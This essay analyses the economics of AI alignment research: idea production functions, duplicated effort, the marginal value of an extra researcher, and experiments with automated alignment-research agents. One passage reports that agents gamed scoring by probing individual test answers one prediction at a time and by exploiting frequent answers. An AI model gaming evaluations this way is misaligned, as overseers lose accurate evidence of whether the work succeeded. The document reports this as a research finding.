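The agents often tried variations on one idea. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained it to prefer one answer over another. When Chen and colleagues started five agents on five different human proposals for preventing jailbreaks, the variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the final scores were no better than without the proposals.

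Variety seemed to matter more in an experiment that Anthropic announced in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap between the two models that it recovered. If the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong model gets 80 per cent when trained on correct labels, a method that reaches 75 per cent has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

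Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents recovered 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents progressed faster and reached higher final scores when each started with a different research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon concentrated on a few approaches.

The two results may be compatible, because Wen and colleagues found that giving agents specific ideas in advance worked much worse than assigning vague directions, and the human proposals in the later study were specific. Neither study varied the number of agents alone, so neither shows how much duplication grows as agents are added, which is what λ measures.

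Chen and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from earlier results. On sycophancy, five agents that could read each other's findings closed 23.3 per cent of the gap after 150 scored methods, compared with 17.1 per cent when they could not. Agents without internet access closed 29.4 per cent when given a survey of the literature and 20.7 per cent without one.

This comparison is close to an ideal test of the standing-on-shoulders effect, because the number of attempts stays the same and only the available knowledge changes. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs under identical conditions differed by more than these figures do. The agents without a survey had also learned much of the literature in training, so the comparison probably understates what past research contributes.

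Restricting the agents' tools made a larger difference. Agents limited to plain training on example answers closed at most 4.5 per cent of the gap, although they could create any examples and proposed more methods than any other group. Letting them also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7 per cent, and removing all the restrictions raised it to 26.4 per cent. These are single runs too, but the differences are large enough to suggest that researchers in a subfield can run out of easy results with one set of tools and find more with another.

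*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that retrains models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks. The agent outperformed methods that did not adapt as they went, as we would expect if earlier attempts help later ones.

### Results that did not carry over

An easy gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0 per cent of one gap and widened the other by 11.9 per cent. They repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks. The teams proposed 1,188 methods in total, and each improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

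Wen and colleagues tested whether two of their agents' methods for judging chat answers could also check mathematics and computer code. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they used the model poorly and that the method may still work.

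The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a question was often correct.

Working directly on a large model may avoid some of the difficulty of transferring a method. Chen and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours the agent tested more than 50 datasets, and the best brought the model's Petri-based alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The comparison covers only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

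### Research without a score

All these experiments needed a score that a program could calculate. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is open-ended and hard to supervise. They first released the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and refers only to "well-characterized" failures.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. In "number go up" work, researchers can use a clear measure to see whether they have improved something. In most empirical alignment research, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they can test their interpretation with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as clarifying what a threat consists of or planning for systems that do not exist yet, people can only think and argue,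 and they often continue to disagree.

A result can be easy to produce but hard to check. Someone might write down the right conceptual argument in an afternoon, while others take years to agree that it is right. Automation could therefore change which results a subfield gets first, from those that are easiest to produce to those that are easiest to score.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) present case studies that show what can happen without a score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use per question and additional computing power. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' paper as a conference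 reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators polled beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was judgement. The agent working on the personas question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on the other question tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer called this a "huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

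More attempts did not help much either. The agent working on the second question revised its paper through ten rounds of AI review, and every round ended in a "weak reject". The reviews included many of the faults the human experts later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used, so the underlying model can't explain the contrast. But the standards differed, and a method can improve a benchmark without being good enough for a leading conference. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues used only two questions, so they can't say how often agents would fail. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar faults,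 and they plan to test newer models.

### Using up scorable problems or making the rest cheaper

If agents quickly solve the problems that a program can score, people will be left with the problems that are hardest to check. Results per human researcher could then fall sharply, even if those problems were no harder than before. An observer might mistake the drop for depletion, when it happened because agents took over the quicker work.

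Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks automated empirical research could make conceptual research easier to check. Agents could run many experiments on how people can supervise AI systems, how models behave in unfamiliar situations and what happens inside them. People would then have better reasons to trust or distrust an AI model's conceptual arguments. Wen and colleagues similarly argue that a general solution to their problem would help train AI systems on tasks that nobody can score.

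Suppose a subfield needs 100 researcher-years of work, 60 on scorable problems and 40 on the rest. If agents can do the scorable part with almost no human time, 40 researcher-years remain. If their results also halve the effort needed for the rest, only 20 remain. But if people must spend 30 researcher-years checking the agents' work, and that work doesn't make the rest easier, 70 remain.

Checking could take this long because errors may be hard to see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could look convincing while containing systematic errors that both people and agents miss, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Negative results are a particular risk because agents record their failed attempts by default. If an agent gives up as early as those in the case studies did, others who read its record may avoid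 an approach that works.

The evidence for quick gains followed by much slower ones comes from measured runs, but the claim that these gains make problems agents cannot score easier to solve still rests mostly on argument. A direct test would give some researchers the agents' results and others only the earlier literature, then compare each group's progress on such a problem.

Researchers can also move problems from one group to the other by inventing new measures. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to shift from proposing and testing methods to designing evaluations. Each good evaluation would give agents new easy results to find. Chen and colleagues could make hundreds of attempts because each took about half an hour of training. But some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and agents studying those failures would get far fewer attempts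 for the same money.

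## What an extra researcher adds, early and late

Someone deciding whether to join a subfield or fund another researcher needs to know the marginal value of the work, which is what one more researcher-year adds compared with what would have happened without it. The idea production function implies that joining early often adds no more than joining late, even if the easy results come first, although the assumptions behind this can fail.

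### Total effort matters, and its timing does not

Suppose researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), φ is below 1, and α stays constant. The equation is then dA/dt = αSA^φ. Dividing both sides by A^φ puts the stock of results on one side and research effort on the other:

A^(−φ) dA/dt = αS

Adding up both sides from the start until some later date T gives

A_T^(1−φ) = A_0^(1−φ) + (1−φ)αE

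A_0 is the stock at the start, A_T is the stock at date T, and E is the total number of researcher-years in between. The final stock depends on total effort but not on its timing. Ten researchers working for ten years leave the same final stock as 50 researchers working only for the last two. This follows from the equation, and nobody has measured it in a real subfield.

Cotton-Barratt's list of 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, shows why. Suppose an extra researcher arrives at the start and solves the first problem with 1 unit of work. Whoever would have solved it moves on to the second, and everyone else moves along the list too. If the others put in 971 units in total, they would have solved the first 80 problems anyway, so the extra unit in effect goes towards the 81st, which takes about 50 units. The early arrival therefore adds about a fiftieth of a problem to the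 final total, the same as someone who contributes one unit at the end.

The next table shows a subfield that grows from 10 results to 100. At the start, each researcher finds one result a year.

| φ | Researcher-years for the first 45 new results | Researcher-years for the last 45 | Total | Results per researcher-year at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 146 | 349 | 495 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 45 | 45 | 90 | 1 |
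| 0.5 | 27 | 16 | 43 | 3.2 |

The last column also shows how much larger the final stock would be if the subfield had started with one extra result and received the same later effort. In general, this increase is (A_T/A_0)^φ results, which here is 10^φ.

### Credit for results that others would have found

If φ = −1, a researcher who joins at the start finds one result in her first year, while one who joins at the end finds a tenth of a result. Yet each raises the final stock of results by only 0.1, because others would have found nine-tenths of the early researcher's result by the end without her.

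If φ = 0.5, the early researcher again finds one result, but the subfield ends up with 3.2 more results than it would have had otherwise, 2.2 of them published by other people. Counting publications therefore overstates an early researcher's contribution when early results make later ones harder to find, and understates it when they make later ones easier.

Getting a result sooner still has value if people can use it in the meantime. In another post from his series on research priorities, Cotton-Barratt works out how much time an extra contribution saves on a single problem. If others would have solved the problem in year n, and they spend R(n) in that year, an extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/R(n) years. The extra dollar also frees a dollar in year n for something else.

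The same rule applies to researchers. If a subfield will have 200 researchers in the year they find the solution, an extra researcher-year today brings the solution forward by 1/200 of a year, or slightly under two days. This is true even if the subfield has only ten researchers now.

For a problem of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt again treats each doubling of total effort, up to some limit, as equally likely to bring the solution, and assumes that effort grows exponentially. An extra researcher-year then brings the solution forward by roughly

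p / (R × ln M) years

on average, where R is the number of researchers now, and p is the chance of success by the time total effort has grown M-fold. With 50 researchers and an even chance of success by the time total effort has grown 100-fold, the gain is 0.5/(50 × 4.6) years, or about 19 hours. The growth rate drops out of the formula. Faster growth brings the solution sooner, but more people are at work when it comes, so the extra year makes less difference.

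Even nineteen hours could be worth a researcher's salary if the solution is valuable enough. The calculation assumes that other people's plans don't change, but an extra researcher might attract others to the problem or persuade a funder that it no longer needs support.

### When timing does matter

Duplicated work is a reason to join a subfield before it becomes crowded. If λ is below 1, the final stock of results depends on the sum of S^λ over the years, not on total effort. With φ = 0, λ = 0.75 and α = 1, ten researchers working for ten years find 56 results, while 100 researchers working for one year find 32. An extra researcher-year adds 0.42 results when ten people are working and 0.24 when 100 are.

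Changes in α can favour waiting. If better tools or AI agents double α five years from now, a researcher-year at that point will be worth two today. The stock of results may also lose value when a new kind of AI system arrives, with early work losing the most.

A deadline also matters, because work done after it is too late to help. For alignment, the deadline might be the arrival of AI systems that would be dangerous without a solution. Nobody knows when that will be, and Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that this uncertainty favours early work. If the deadline comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so with diminishing returns each researcher-year makes more difference.

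In the example with φ = −1, suppose the deadline is equally likely to come after another 100 researcher-years or after another 495. An extra year of work now adds 0.22 results by the early deadline or 0.1 by the late one, for an average of 0.16. Someone who waits until the early date has passed adds an average of only 0.05, because their work contributes only if the deadline is late.

With φ = 0.5, an extra year of work adds more by a late deadline than by an early one, because its results have longer to help other researchers. Working now is still better than waiting, since work done now counts toward both deadlines. But the argument for concentrating on the early deadline no longer holds, because it depends on diminishing returns.

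Cotton-Barratt also tried to put numbers on the choice between two kinds of safety work. One kind is useful if roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, and the other if it arrives in the 50 years after that. He multiplied three ratios, using median guesses from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute:

- The early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one.
- Work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, because people could see more clearly what it would require.
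- The late scenario would receive 10 times as much total work, so an extra unit would make a tenth of the difference there.

The product is about 3.3, so work aimed at the early scenario came out roughly three times as valuable, even though that scenario seemed much less likely.

A second version of his model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone raises the total effort so far by 1 per cent, the total stays 1 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Late scenarios then lose their disadvantage, because today's contribution grows along with the field. The comparison depends instead on how much work each problem has already received, and the median guess was three times as much for the late scenario. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so in this version work on the late scenario is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

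Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two versions. The guesses came from five to eight people and varied so widely that combining the most extreme ones in the first version gives anything from about 0.1 to about 150. He concludes only that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and that people may be neglecting the early scenario. One reason he gives is that few people want to spend 20 years on something that will probably look pointless afterwards.

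The early scenario now seems more likely than it did in 2015. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the dates, from mid-2027 to 2035, by which leaders of AI companies expect to fully automate AI research. These leaders have commercial reasons to sound confident, and automated research isn't quite the same as human-level AI. But if the two scenarios were equally likely and the other guesses still held, the first version would favour the early scenario by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1.

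### Sequences and poor foresight

The equation has no minimum time for research. With φ = 0.5, it implies that about 520 researchers could take the subfield in the table from 10 results to 100 in a month. In practice, some steps have to wait for others. If a solution needs five steps in sequence and each takes at least two years, a thousand researchers who arrive four years before the deadline can complete at most two.

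The philosopher Toby Ord raised this point in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a group to which Cotton-Barratt also belonged. Ord compared such research to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one floor before starting the next. But he was less sure of this effect than of any other he discussed. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades early. Soares's model, in which every leading researcher needs 30 years, is a much stronger version of the same idea.

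Ord's main argument, however, favors later work, because problems far in the future are hard to see clearly. A researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer might later learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, that policy work would have been more useful, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

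He recommended that people spend the early years on things that stay useful whichever problem turns out to matter:

- Working out which direction to take, since a change of course helps more the earlier it happens.
- Building skills and making organisations work better, because people then have longer to use the improvement.
- Bringing in money and people, who may go on to bring in others. An early hour of this work could produce a hundred hours of later work.

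Ord thought that such work could be ten times as valuable as average. He still thought some early research on specific problems was worthwhile, because it could show whether a risk was credible, persuade academics to take it seriously, or keep a movement from becoming too abstract to hold together. On this view, early results are valuable mainly for their effect on later effort. Increasing S also has a delayed benefit, as an early result does when φ is positive, but that benefit doesn't depend on anyone's results being reusable.

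Ord's advice depended on having plenty of time. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he expected most of the risk to come 25 to 35 years after he wrote. According to Arb Research, the field is growing by about 20 per cent a year. Even if earlier recruitment caused all of that growth, one extra recruit would become two after about four years and ten only after 12 or 13. If the deadline is in the early 2030s, one recruit can't become ten in time at that rate.

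A shorter horizon also weakens the argument from nearsightedness. Researchers can now experiment on systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones, whereas in 2014 they had to guess what the dangerous ones would look like. Wentworth would dispute this, since he expects the design of AI to change again before superintelligence. If he is right, researchers may still be nearsighted, even with only a few years left.

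### How many people work on each subfield

Arb Research estimated how many full-time researchers worked on each of several dozen agendas in the year to November 2025. The last column of this table applies Cotton-Barratt's rule to some of those estimates. It shows how much sooner later results would arrive with one extra researcher-year, if the number of researchers stayed the same and nobody duplicated anyone else's work.

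| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers | Time saved by one extra researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | 2–4 days |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 4–7 days |
| Monitoring chains of thought | 10–100 | 4–37 days |
| Emergent misalignment | 10–50 | 7–37 days |
| Control (getting safe work from models that may be misaligned) | 5–50 | 7–73 days |
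| Training strong models with weak supervisors | 2–20 | 18–183 days |

The ranges are wide because the reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. Some people also work on several agendas, so the numbers can't be added. But the differences between agendas are large enough that a year spent on weak supervision probably advances that agenda more than a year spent on reverse-engineering advances reverse-engineering, whatever φ is. Whether that year does more good depends on how much each agenda matters.

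The size of the whole field is equally uncertain. One count of staff at AI safety organisations found about 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. It left out many people at universities and companies who do similar work without the label, and one academic centre listed with 10 researchers thought 18 was closer. It also counted one organisation twice. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on a single activity, the routine training that AI companies use to improve their models' behaviour. Depending on who is counted, a newcomer to alignment could be joining hundreds of people or well over a thousand.

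For someone who expects easy results to run out, a subfield's future growth matters more than its present size. Suppose two subfields each have ten researchers and φ = −1, as in the earlier example. If the first will receive another 100 researcher-years before the deadline, an extra researcher-year adds 0.22 results. If the second will soon become popular and receive 495, an extra researcher-year adds 0.1, so the subfield that will stay small is the better choice. When φ is positive, the popular subfield is better because more people will be there to use the early results.

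### An extra applicant is not always an extra researcher

These calculations assume that one more person joins and nobody else leaves or stays away as a result. But the number of jobs is often fixed. Many research fellowships in AI safety accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, so anyone who gets a place takes it from someone else. If the successful applicant would find 1.2 results a year and the next candidate 1.1, choosing the first adds 0.1 results a year, plus whatever the second does elsewhere. A funder who pays for one more place, so that the next candidate also gets in, adds the whole 1.1.

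Experienced researchers may be an exception. Hiring managers say the field has many promising juniors and too few people to supervise them, and these fellowships expect to produce more than 2,000 graduates in 2026. Suppose a supervisor produces half a result less each year but raises the output of each of four juniors from half a result a year to one. She adds a net 1.5 results a year, even if the subfield has few easy ones left.

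At least $70 million has gone into AI safety talent programmes, but nobody has good data on how much difference they make. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* audited 17 of them and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Those that estimated their own effect asked participants what they would otherwise have done.

Because the programmes have low acceptance rates, they could fairly easily compare the people they accept with similar people they reject. They could follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place, or choose at random among those near the cut-off, and see how many of those rejected went on to do alignment research anyway. This would show whether a programme changed people's careers. Finding out whether those careers changed the final stock of results is much harder, because it requires knowing what other researchers would have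 found without them.

### Signs that a subfield is depleted or cheaper to enter

A prospective researcher can't observe φ directly, but can look for signs of it. Each of them has at least one other explanation.

| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Results per researcher fall | Depletion | More people may be duplicating work, or many may be new |
| Gains on the main benchmark shrink | Depletion | Scores may be near their ceiling, or the benchmark may no longer reflect the problem |
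| Newcomers often find that someone has already had their idea | Depletion | They may have similar training and have read the same few papers |
| Experienced researchers move to other topics | Depletion | New AI systems may offer even easier problems, or the method may never have worked |
| Newcomers publish sooner | Cheaper entry | Their results may be smaller, or AI agents may be doing more of the work |
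| Repeating a known experiment takes less effort | Cheaper entry | The saving may happen only once, and a repeat is not a new result |
| People from other fields start to contribute | Cheaper entry | Funding or fashion may have attracted them |
| Papers increase faster than researchers | Cheaper entry | The count of researchers may miss most of the authors |

The last sign is especially misleading for alignment as a whole, because most of the rise in papers came from authors whom the staff counts leave out. By one classification, three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 48 papers on AI safety in 2022 and 744 in 2025. Dividing these by the staff counts of 300 and 600 gives 0.16 papers per researcher in 2022 and 1.24 in 2025, an apparent rise of almost eightfold. But of the 2026 papers whose full text was available, only about one in six had a confirmed link to the safety organisations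 and funders on the classifiers' list.

The volume of work can also stay high after experienced researchers have lost confidence in a method. Arb Research lists 44 works on sparse coding from the year to November 2025, compared with 33 on reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority during that year. Papers take months to write and publish, so many of the 44 probably began before the disappointing comparisons came out.

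The time that similar newcomers need to produce a result of similar value would be a better sign of depletion than the number of papers. Each year, a subfield could give a few newcomers new problems, chosen by the same rule, and record the hours they spent. Outside judges could then rate the results without knowing which year they came from. A rise in the hours per useful result would suggest depletion, but the people choosing the problems might also get better at spotting easy ones, which would hide some of it.

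Such records should separate the effort of learning to do experiments from that of finding something new. Suppose a newcomer once needed six months to repeat a standard experiment and another four to get a new result. Shared tools have since cut the first step to a week, but the second now takes eight months. The subfield looks easier to join because the total has fallen from ten months to just over eight, even though each new result takes twice as long for someone who already has the tools.
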